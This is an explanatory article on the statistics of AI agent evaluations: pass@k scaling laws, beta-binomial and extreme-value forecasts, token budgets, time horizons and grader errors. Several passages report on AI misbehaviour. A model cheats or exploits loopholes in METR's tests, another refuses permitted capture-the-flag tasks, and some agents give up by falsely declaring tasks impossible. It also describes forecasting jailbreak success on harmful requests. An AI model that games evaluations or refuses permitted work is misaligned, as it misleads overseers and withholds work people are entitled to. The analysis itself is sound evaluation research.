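On a single task, the probability that every run fails shrinks exponentially. At p = 50%, ten runs leave a 0.1% chance of no success. The average over a benchmark improves much more slowly. Brown and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models and found that, on many maths and programming benchmarks,

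pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most tasks have a success, the share still unsolved is about a × k^(−b). This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in runs divides the unsolved share by the same number.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both patterns can hold at once. Easy tasks are soon solved, so the tasks that remain have smaller and smaller values of p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. The average unsolved share after k runs is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine runs and 1% after 99. Of the tasks still unsolved after 99 runs, 95% have p below 3%.

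Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears at large k exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means that more tasks have tiny success probabilities, so the unsolved share falls more slowly as runs are added. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already fitted a model of this kind to Brown and colleagues' data and found exponents of around 0.35. At that exponent, ten times as many runs cut the unsolved share by slightly more than half, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many runs.

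The power law fails if the benchmark lacks enough very hard tasks. When researchers tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, every request worked at least once within their budget, and the share of unsuccessful requests fell faster than a power law. If some tasks are impossible, the curve flattens instead, so Levi's formula includes a ceiling below 100%. No real benchmark can follow a power law forever, because eventually only the hardest solvable task is left, and the probability that every attempt at it fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

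### Extending the curve

The simplest way to predict pass@k beyond the available runs is to estimate it for small k, plot the estimates on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe several problems with this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The plotted points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. The curve may also not have reached its final slope.

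For example, suppose the unsolved share after k runs is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term is larger at small k but shrinks quickly, while the second, which represents a few very hard tasks, shrinks slowly. The share falls from 95% after one run to 12% after ten. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.2% after 1,000 runs, but the formula gives 1.3%, almost seven times as much.

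Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of p across tasks. They sort the tasks into bins by observed success rate and adjust a scaled beta distribution, or a similar curve, until it matches the share of tasks in each bin. A task with no successes goes into the lowest bin, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that its p is exactly zero. On artificial data with a known exponent, this "discretized" fit had about a tenth of the straight line's relative error. Kazdan and colleagues, a group with some of the same researchers, later found that the bins distort the fitted distribution and make predictions of pass@k too low at large k.

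Their replacement, the beta-binomial fit, uses the exact number of successes on each task. It assumes that each task's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution. The probability of s successes in n runs of a task is then

C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it largest. The number of runs can differ between tasks. The prediction is

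pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

If the fit gives α = 0.2 and β = 2, the average success probability is 9%. The predicted pass@k is 24% for five runs, 56% for a hundred and 72% for a thousand. In this model, the unsolved share falls as k^(−α) at large k, so fitting a beta distribution always means assuming a power law.

#### Running the unsolved tasks again

Kazdan and colleagues combine the fit with a rule for choosing which task to run next. They pick the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest runs and then at random. Every task therefore gets one run, then the tasks that failed get another, and so on. A task that has succeeded once gets no more runs until all the others have succeeded too, so if even one task is impossible, the solved tasks never get another run.

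This differs from the best division of runs for estimating an agent's average score, which favours tasks with p near 50%. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simple estimator of pass@k and a large budget, the best number of runs per task is proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1))

For k = 100, this is largest at p = 0.5%. A task with an estimated p of 50% needs very few runs, because even if the true value were 40% or 60%, the task would almost certainly be solved within 100 attempts.

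The rule helps most when a benchmark mixes many easy tasks with a few very hard ones. In one simulation, half the tasks had p = 30% and the other half were impossible. With equal numbers of runs, the fit couldn't separate impossible tasks from hard ones and predicted too many successes at k = 1,000. When the unsolved tasks got more runs, the prediction quickly came close to the correct 50%. But when most tasks are hard, as they often will be for an evaluator studying rare successes, the rule spreads runs almost evenly and helps little.

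#### How accurate the predictions are

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming contests, school maths competitions and harmful requests. They used small parts of each record to predict pass@k and compared the predictions with the values from all 10,000 attempts. Their main comparison used a budget of 10,000 attempts across all problems, or roughly 80 each. The beta-binomial predictions were closest to the recorded values across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

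The straight line did worst, often predicting success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues define that line by treating pass@k itself as a power law, which must eventually exceed 100% if it keeps rising. The formula exp(−a × k^(−b)) never exceeds 100%, so their test probably understates how well straight-line methods can do.

They also report errors for artificial data with 64 tasks, a budget of 256 attempts and p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting pass@1000, in percentage points.

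| Method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts for unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Discretized beta | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This was an easy test for the beta-binomial fit, because an even spread is a beta distribution. The true pass@1000 is also about 99.9%, so someone who always answered "100%" would have had a typical error of 0.3 points or less. Although the table is good evidence against the discretized fit, it only weakly supports replacing it with the beta-binomial fit.

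Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) later tested more models in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions and add confidence intervals. They had 80 attempts per task for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, all in maths or science. Using ten attempts per task, they predicted the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with a mean error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for putting the observed success rates into the formula. The unbiased estimator was more accurate than the mixture when k was no larger than the number of attempts, so they recommend the mixture only for larger k.

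On a benchmark of 30 maths problems with five attempts each, their 95% intervals for 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide, which shows how little a few attempts can establish. The intervals contained the value from the full record for all 20 models. This check is slightly generous because the intervals also allow for uncertainty about which tasks are in the benchmark, while the full record covers the same 30 problems.

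### What a few runs leave open

A few runs may not determine the answer, even when the fitted curve looks precise. Suppose an evaluator runs each task once and half the runs succeed. Every task might have a 50% chance of success on each run, which makes pass@2 75%, or half the tasks might always succeed and half always fail, which makes it 50%. The evaluator couldn't distinguish these cases by running a million tasks once each, but could by running each task a second time.

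*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) generalises this. If an evaluator runs each task n times and pools the results, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across the tasks. Pass@k depends on the averages up to pᵏ. Adding tasks makes the first n averages more precise but doesn't determine the next one.

They also give a simple range that requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. If a share q of tasks shows no success in n runs, the share still unsolved after k runs lies between

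q^(k/n) and q

The upper end applies when all the unsolved tasks are impossible. The lower end applies when all tasks have the same p, so that each further set of n runs leaves a share q of the remaining tasks unsolved. With q = 40%, n = 10 and k = 100, the range is 0.4¹⁰ (0.01%) to 40%. The table shows three benchmarks, each with about 40% of tasks unsolved after ten runs.

| Success probabilities | Unsolved after 100 runs |
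|---|---|
| Every task has p = 8.8% | 0.01% |
| p follows Beta(0.5, 2.1) | 14% |
| 60% of tasks are certain and 40% impossible | 40% |

These figures treat q as known exactly. If 40 of 100 randomly drawn tasks show no success, the 95% interval for q is about 30% to 50%. The range for k = 100 then widens to between 0.0007% and 50%.

The full success counts can narrow the range. In the first benchmark, about 38% of tasks would have exactly one success in ten runs and 17% would have two. In the third, every task would have either ten successes or none. With enough tasks, we could identify either of these benchmarks from its counts, and that would determine the prediction. Most benchmarks are mixtures, so some uncertainty remains.

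To see how much, Singh and Singh used the 10,000-answer records of Brown and colleagues. They calculated what an evaluator with unlimited tasks of the same kinds could learn from 16 or 64 runs per task. The table shows what share of tasks could still be unsolved after 1,000 runs.

| Model and benchmark | Value from the full record | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
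| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school maths) | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 64 runs per task, the ranges are narrow, so the theoretical limit matters little on these benchmarks. But agent evaluations rarely have even 16 runs per task. They also have a limited number of tasks, and with only a hundred or so, the success counts themselves are uncertain.

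#### Where the beta-binomial fit goes wrong

Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to the counts from 64 runs. For this comparison, they gave tasks with no recorded success a small positive p. The beta-binomial model predicted that the smaller language model would leave 8.7% of MATH tasks unsolved after 1,000 runs (reference value 6.6%). For the larger language model, it predicted 4.3% on MATH (reference value 3.0%) and 72.3% on CodeContests (reference value 68.1%).

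On GSM8K, the fit predicted an unsolved share of 0.001%, less than 1/85 of the lowest plausible value. Nearly all of the failures after 1,000 runs came from one task, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model had solved each of the other 126 tasks more than 20% of the time. A smooth beta curve fitted to those easy tasks gives almost no probability to such a low success rate.

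How much this error matters depends on the question. Pass@1000 was about 99.8%, and the fit predicted 99.999%, so the error would be tiny by the squared-error measure that Kazdan and colleagues use. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the hardest task will be solved needs the part of the distribution that the fit got wrong. The fit itself doesn't reveal this problem, because its precision comes from the assumed shape. Singh and Singh recommend reporting such a forecast next to the range that the counts allow, and testing it on runs that weren't used in the fit.

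Giving unsolved tasks more runs provides more information about them, but any prediction beyond that number of runs still needs an assumption.

### Forecasting from the most extreme cases

The whole distribution of p matters less if the evaluator only wants to predict the most extreme cases. Jones and colleagues predict such cases for harmful responses. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They predict the largest of these probabilities among many more queries than they tested.

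The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

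The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p for the top query by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 queries has a probability of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) and the best of 1,000 has one in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. The best of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of −4.5, or about one in 32,000, and the best of 100,000 should have a probability of about one in 2,400.

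Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

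Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for safety. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative. Each forecast depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can change it considerably. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt to the model's responses.

Applying the method to agents would be expensive. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model, without sampling responses. An evaluator can't directly read the probability that an agent will complete a task. Running 1,000 variants of an agent task 100 times each would cost about $1 million at AISI's average price of $10 a run, and most variants with p below 1% would show no success. The forecast would also be about new variants of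 the task, so the evaluator couldn't use it to predict what more runs of one variant would achieve.

### From small token budgets to large ones

Predicting the effect of longer runs is harder still. A run that stops at 10 million tokens gives no direct information about what would happen in the next 10 million. Suppose an agent's success rate is 4% at 10 million tokens, 8% at 20 million and 12% at 40 million. If every doubling continues to add four points, the rate will be 20% at 160 million. But if all the unfinished runs are stuck, it will stay at 12%, and if they are all close to a solution, it could be far higher than 20%.

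Measured budget curves give some guidance, but they don't transfer well between agents. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of newer models generally kept rising. An evaluator who chose a budget using the older models would have stopped the newer ones too soon. Test conditions also affected the curves. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve for Claude Opus 4 levelled off when the model didn't learn whether its answers were correct, but was still rising at the budget limit when it did.

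The slope at small budgets can also be misleading. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, long sessions eventually improved more slowly than fresh attempts would have. For comparison, they prove that making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first person wins with odds of n to m. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale.

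Several of the agents improved faster than this at small budgets, so extrapolating from their early slope would have overestimated their later improvement. These problems have continuous scores, so the results don't directly show how the probability of a first success would change.

More flexible formulas can fit such bends. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation of how a model's error rate on maths competition problems changes as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) gets longer. Liu and colleagues mention another project, EdgeBench, that fits an S-shaped curve to agents' scores over time. A fitted formula may predict well for the kind of task that produced the data, but it can't account for a late step that no run in the data reached.

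### Runs that learn from each other or fail together

All the formulas for pass@k assume that p stays the same from one run to the next. But a person who keeps trying will usually learn from failures and change the instructions, and an agent may keep notes on earlier runs. Suppose p is 1% on the first run and each failure raises it by one percentage point. The chance of a success within ten runs is then 43%, compared with 10% if p stays at 1%. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their method, including agents that revise code after seeing test results.

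Learning can reverse the ranking of two methods as the budget grows, so a comparison at a small budget may not hold at a larger one. In the programming experiment by Li and Shi, separate answers solved 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens, while a method that revised its program after each test solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate answers solved 78% and the revising method solved 93%. The small drop for separate answers is within the variation between repeats.

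Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect and make predictions too high. Suppose a task depends on a website that works on half of all days. The agent succeeds in 20% of runs when the site works and never when it doesn't. An evaluator who spreads the runs over many days will estimate p at 10% and pass@20 at 88%. But someone who makes all 20 runs on one day has a 49% chance of at least one success.

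Levi models runs as progressively less independent, with run number i counting as only i^(−κ) of an independent run. With κ = 0.5, a hundred runs count as about 19 independent runs. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred runs is then 17%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. This model fit the data of Brown and colleagues at large k about as well as the explanation that tasks differ in difficulty. The shape of a benchmark's pass@k curve therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but differences between sessions in the success rate on a single task can.

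## How budgets and scoring rules distort reported results

An evaluator who makes only a few runs will usually miss a rare success, and when one does occur, the observed success rate is far too high. Suppose the true success rate p is 2% and each evaluator makes ten runs. All ten runs fail in 82% of evaluations (0.98¹⁰). In the other 18%, at least one run succeeds, so the observed rate is at least 10%, and it averages about 11% (2%/18.3%).

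Direct sampling is still unbiased, because the zeros and the high values average out to 2%. Bias appears when people publish, quote or remember only the successes, which make the agent seem to succeed more than five times as often as it does.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times and publishes the result only if at least one run succeeds. Exactly one success would then appear in 91% of published results if the success rate p were 2%, and in nearly all of them if p were one in a million. A single published success therefore proves that the agent can do the task, but it sets no lower limit on p above zero. The interval of 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten runs holds only if the evaluator would also have published a result of zero successes.

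Within a benchmark, selecting only the tasks an agent has solved inflates its estimated success rate. If an agent has a 2% chance of success per attempt on each of 100 hard tasks and attempts each one ten times, it will solve about 18 of them, with an average observed success rate of 11% on those 18. With ten new attempts at each of the 18, it would solve only about three. Someone who used these tasks to test the next version of the agent might conclude that it had become worse, even if it had not changed.

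### Picking the best of several agents or settings

Evaluators often try several prompts, scaffolds or models and report the best result. Suppose a team tries eight prompts on one task with ten runs each, and the true success rate p is 2% per run with every prompt. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt produces a success, and the best prompt's observed rate averages 9.3%.

The highest score on a benchmark also tends to be too high, though by a smaller amount. If ten agents have the same true score and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu point out that benchmark reports often emphasise a single leading score without giving its uncertainty, even when the leaders are only a few points apart.

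Trying many prompts is sensible when the aim is to find out what a determined user could achieve. But using the same runs to choose the best-scoring prompt and to estimate its success rate biases the estimate upward. New runs of the chosen prompt would give an unbiased estimate, and the evaluator should also state how many prompts they tried.

Chance also produces apparent declines. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. If two models each solve a task half the time and each gets five runs, the newer one will do worse 38% of the time. Some of the declines may therefore be due to chance, at least on tasks of medium difficulty.

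### Requiring two successes out of five

Some evaluators require more than one success to guard against lucky results. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two runs, usually out of five. They say this separates tasks a model can solve repeatedly from those it solved once by luck. The table shows how often a task meets this rule.

| Success probability p | At least one success in five runs | At least two successes |
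|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% |

The rule makes sense for someone who needs an agent to work repeatedly. It also protects against grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred, and these errors are independent, an impossible task has a 5% chance of at least one pass in five runs but only a 0.1% chance of at least two. But the rule is much too strict for someone who needs only one success, because it discards most tasks with p = 10% and nearly all tasks with p = 1%.

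The result also depends on the number of runs. With ten runs instead of five, a task with p = 10% would count as reached 26% of the time, so evaluators can't compare reach figures from different numbers of runs.

McFadyen and colleagues ask whether newer models improve by reaching new tasks or by solving tasks more reliably, but the threshold makes the two hard to tell apart. They measure reliability only on the tasks a model has reached, and a reached task has at least two successes in five attempts, so its observed success rate is at least 40%. If a new model raises p from 10% to 30% on many tasks, the share of them it reaches will rise from 8% to 47%, but the average observed success rate on the reached tasks will rise only from 42% to 48%.

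On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks of average difficulty, reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability rose by about 22 points. Both improvements are probably real, but some of the gain in reach likely comes from greater reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

The choice of tasks affects efficiency figures too. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per success as the oldest when each was measured on the tasks it had reached itself, but about 40% as many on the 27 of 71 tasks that every model had reached.

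### Token limits and time horizons

A token limit can change whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could change a risk assessment. Token limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving, many of which use a measure called the time horizon.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that this is not how long an agent can work by itself, since agents usually finish much faster than people. To estimate the horizon, evaluators run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve. The one that METR (2026) described in March is

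success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

Neither horizon gives much information about rare successes. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts a 1% success rate on tasks of about 400 hours, but METR's longest task in March took under 30 hours.

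#### How the limit changes the trend

AISI uses the 80% horizon for its capture-the-flag tasks. It fitted the curve to models' success rates at different token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Older models gained less from the larger budget, so the trend also became steeper. Suppose raising the budget increases an older model's horizon from 10 to 20 minutes and a newer model's from 2 to 14 hours. With the small budget, the newer model's horizon is 12 times as long, or 3.6 doublings. With the large budget, it is 42 times as long, or 5.4 doublings in the same number of months. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.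 That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

AISI kept the low limit in its regular tracking because a constant limit makes models comparable over time, according to its May post estimating how fast cyber capability is advancing. Without one, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The resulting trend measures what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, but it is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

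Published horizons for the same model can differ for several reasons at once. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours on cyber tasks, with a budget of 2 million tokens. METR estimated 12 hours for the same model on software tasks. Because both the tasks and the budgets differ, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the token limit.

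#### How uncertain the horizons are

As of May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. The 14-hour figure therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

AISI and METR estimate uncertainty by resampling their own results. They repeatedly draw tasks at random, then runs within each task, and refit the curve each time. METR first draws families of similar tasks. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted horizons. This method accounts for the small number of tasks, but it handles rare outcomes badly. If an agent failed a task in all eight runs, every resample of that task will also contain only failures, as though the agent's success rate on it were known to be zero.

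Even so, the intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out. METR's March analysis also found that reasonable changes to the method could move the estimate a lot:

- When METR replaced all failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and stretch it towards longer tasks, so a better record produced a lower horizon.
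- Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well.
- METR had been using a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

AISI's fit also uses a penalty, though it may differ from METR's. METR's penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, so a similar one would not explain AISI's high figure.

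Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

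Doubling times seem more stable than horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about human completion times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend, but a token limit affects some models more than others, which is why AISI's trend changed so much.

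Longer tasks would help with the extrapolation problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a low token limit would distort the results even more.

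### Which answers count

An agent may submit several answers in one run, and the success rate depends on which of them the evaluator counts. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted a run as successful if any one of them was correct. The table shows how many percentage points this added compared with counting only the first submission. (For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, a success here means a score above the median.)

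| Benchmark | Agent not told whether it was right | Agent told |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate with feedback was twice as high after repeated submissions as after the first. The increase can be even larger when success is rare. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being right, a run of twelve answers has an 11% chance of including a correct one.

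Agents without feedback sometimes gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, but these runs still counted as successes. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept a correct repair once they found it.

The right scoring rule depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, and a programmer can run tests, so crediting any correct attempt is realistic for them. Someone who asks a medical question and gets three different answers usually can't tell which is best. McFadyen and colleagues accept that telling an agent whether its answer is right is less realistic for open-ended expert questions. They also removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since an agent with this feedback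 can try every option.

### False passes and missed successes

The earlier example, in which half of the apparent successes were false, is one case of a general formula. If the grader passes a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones,

false share of recorded successes = (1 − p)f/((1 − p)f + p(1 − m))

Even with an accurate grader, many recorded successes can be false when p is small enough. McFadyen and colleagues checked the Humanity's Last Exam grader against two stronger models and found that it wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so f is about 0.05% and m is 12%. At these rates, about 5% of recorded successes will be false if 1% of answers are correct, and 34% will be false if 0.1% are correct. The estimate of f is based on a single error, and its 95% interval extends to 0.26%, which would raise the two shares to 23%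 and 75%.

These rates are per answer, so false passes are more common in runs that submit many answers.

Three of the 20 questions in the check accounted for 22 of the grader's 23 errors. In most of the errors, the grader rejected a correct answer. If the grader consistently rejects correct answers to a question, an agent could solve that question regularly and still score zero in a thousand runs.

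#### Runs in which the agent cheats

When a run passes the test but breaks the rules of the task, the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as a success, a failure or neither. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that this choice enormously changed the model's estimated time horizon.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
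| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any other public model METR had tested. The results were especially fragile because METR had few long tasks. The Decoder counted only five tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data from several of the informative long tasks.

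A cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have succeeded honestly. Suppose that in ten runs an agent succeeds honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. If the evaluator had blocked the cheating, the agent might have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of those five runs, so its success rate would have been between 20% and 70%. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 2/5 = 40%, which is correct only if the agent cheats equally often on runs it could and couldn't have completed honestly. An agent may well cheat most when it is stuck, which would make 40% too high. The evaluator can fix the loophole and run the task again, or at least report all three figures (20%, 40% and 70%).

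### What reading the transcripts reveals

AISI examined 6,390 transcripts, which record an agent's messages, its commands and their results, from an older test. In that test, nine models dating from February 2024 to May 2025 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each, with a token limit of 2.5 million.

One model refused to work on the tasks in at least 30% of its runs. In those runs, about 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually entered them in the tool meant for submitting flags. Across 710 runs, it used that tool about 60,000 times. The success rate alone would have made these runs look like failures to find the flag. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

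A score of zero successes is weaker evidence that a model can't complete an attack if some of the runs were refusals. Ten genuine failures give an upper limit of 26% on p. If three of the ten runs were refusals, the seven real attempts give a limit of 35%, and if all ten were refusals, there is no limit. Refusals do count as failures when estimating how often the model would complete an attack as its developer supplies it, but not when estimating what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

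Other models gave up gradually, by no longer using their tools, declaring the task impossible or writing instructions for the user to follow. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI thought that better prompts might have raised that share. In such cases, a result of zero may be due as much to the scaffold's instructions as to the model.

AISI manually reviewed only runs that the grader had marked as failures. This is a good way to find missed successes and broken tools, but it can't reveal false passes. AISI also looked for extremely short transcripts, which would have suggested a guessed flag or a faulty grader, and found none.

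Evaluators who investigate only disappointing results bias the score upward. If they fix only the tasks with zero successes, they will remove errors that lower the score and keep those that raise it.

When successes are rare, finding false passes takes much less work than finding missed successes. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs and the grader passes 20 of them. Someone can read all 20. But if that person reads 100 of the 980 failures and finds no mistakes, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the failures could still be missed successes, which is more than the measured success rate of 2%. An easier check is to give the grader correct solutions in several forms and see whether it accepts them.

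### What evaluators should disclose about a zero

A reader can interpret a zero only with enough information about how the evaluator obtained it.

| Information | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, including any left out | How large p could still be |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and the share of runs that each limit stopped | Whether longer runs might have succeeded |
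| Total money spent | The least that a success is likely to cost |
| Model version, scaffold, prompts and feedback | Which agent the zero applies to |
| Scoring rule and checks of the grader | Whether the evaluator could have missed a success |
| Stopping rule, and other tasks or settings tried | Whether the evaluator selected the result |

For example, an evaluator might report that an agent failed in all 20 planned runs, which cost $300 in total, and that 14 of the runs reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The upper bound on p at that budget is then 14%, and a success probably costs at least $100. But the agent was still working when most of the runs ended, so the result is weak evidence about what it would do with 200 million tokens. If only one run had reached the token limit, raising the limit alone would probably not have helped much.

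Irregular recommends that evaluators count the money spent on helping the model, such as on tools or human assistance, as well as the cost of running it. Finding no successes after months of expert work on the scaffold is stronger evidence than finding none with a basic setup and the same number of runs.

#### What developers and benchmark authors disclose

Most published evaluations leave out much of this. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources up to about May 2026, including system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests and risks), announcements, leaderboards and benchmark papers.

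| Information | Sources that did not give it |
|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 93% |
| Limit on cost | 93% |
| Limit on time | 77% |
| Limit on tokens | 69% |
| Number of runs per task | 56% |
| Number of answers allowed per run | 46% |

Some sources may not mention a limit because they didn't set one, so the first four rows probably overstate the problem. But every evaluation has a number of runs, and more than half of the sources didn't report it.

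Three of the sources are system or model cards from 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the number of runs (five), the number of answers allowed (one) and the time limits for TerminalBench, but no token limit. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one run and one answer per task for SWE-Bench Pro, and none of these details for TerminalBench. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking stated only that the model had one answer per question on HealthBench. None of the three gave a cost limit. The comparison covers only the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues studied, so the cards may give more detail about other tests.

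Disclosure of budget limits can vary even within one document. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task for TerminalBench but did not report any kind of limit for SWE-Bench Pro.

Cost figures are even rarer. Among system cards from 2025, Irregular found them only in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card and an update to the GPT-5.2 card. The first gave the average cost of all runs and of successful runs on a test of finding software flaws. The second gave the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges.
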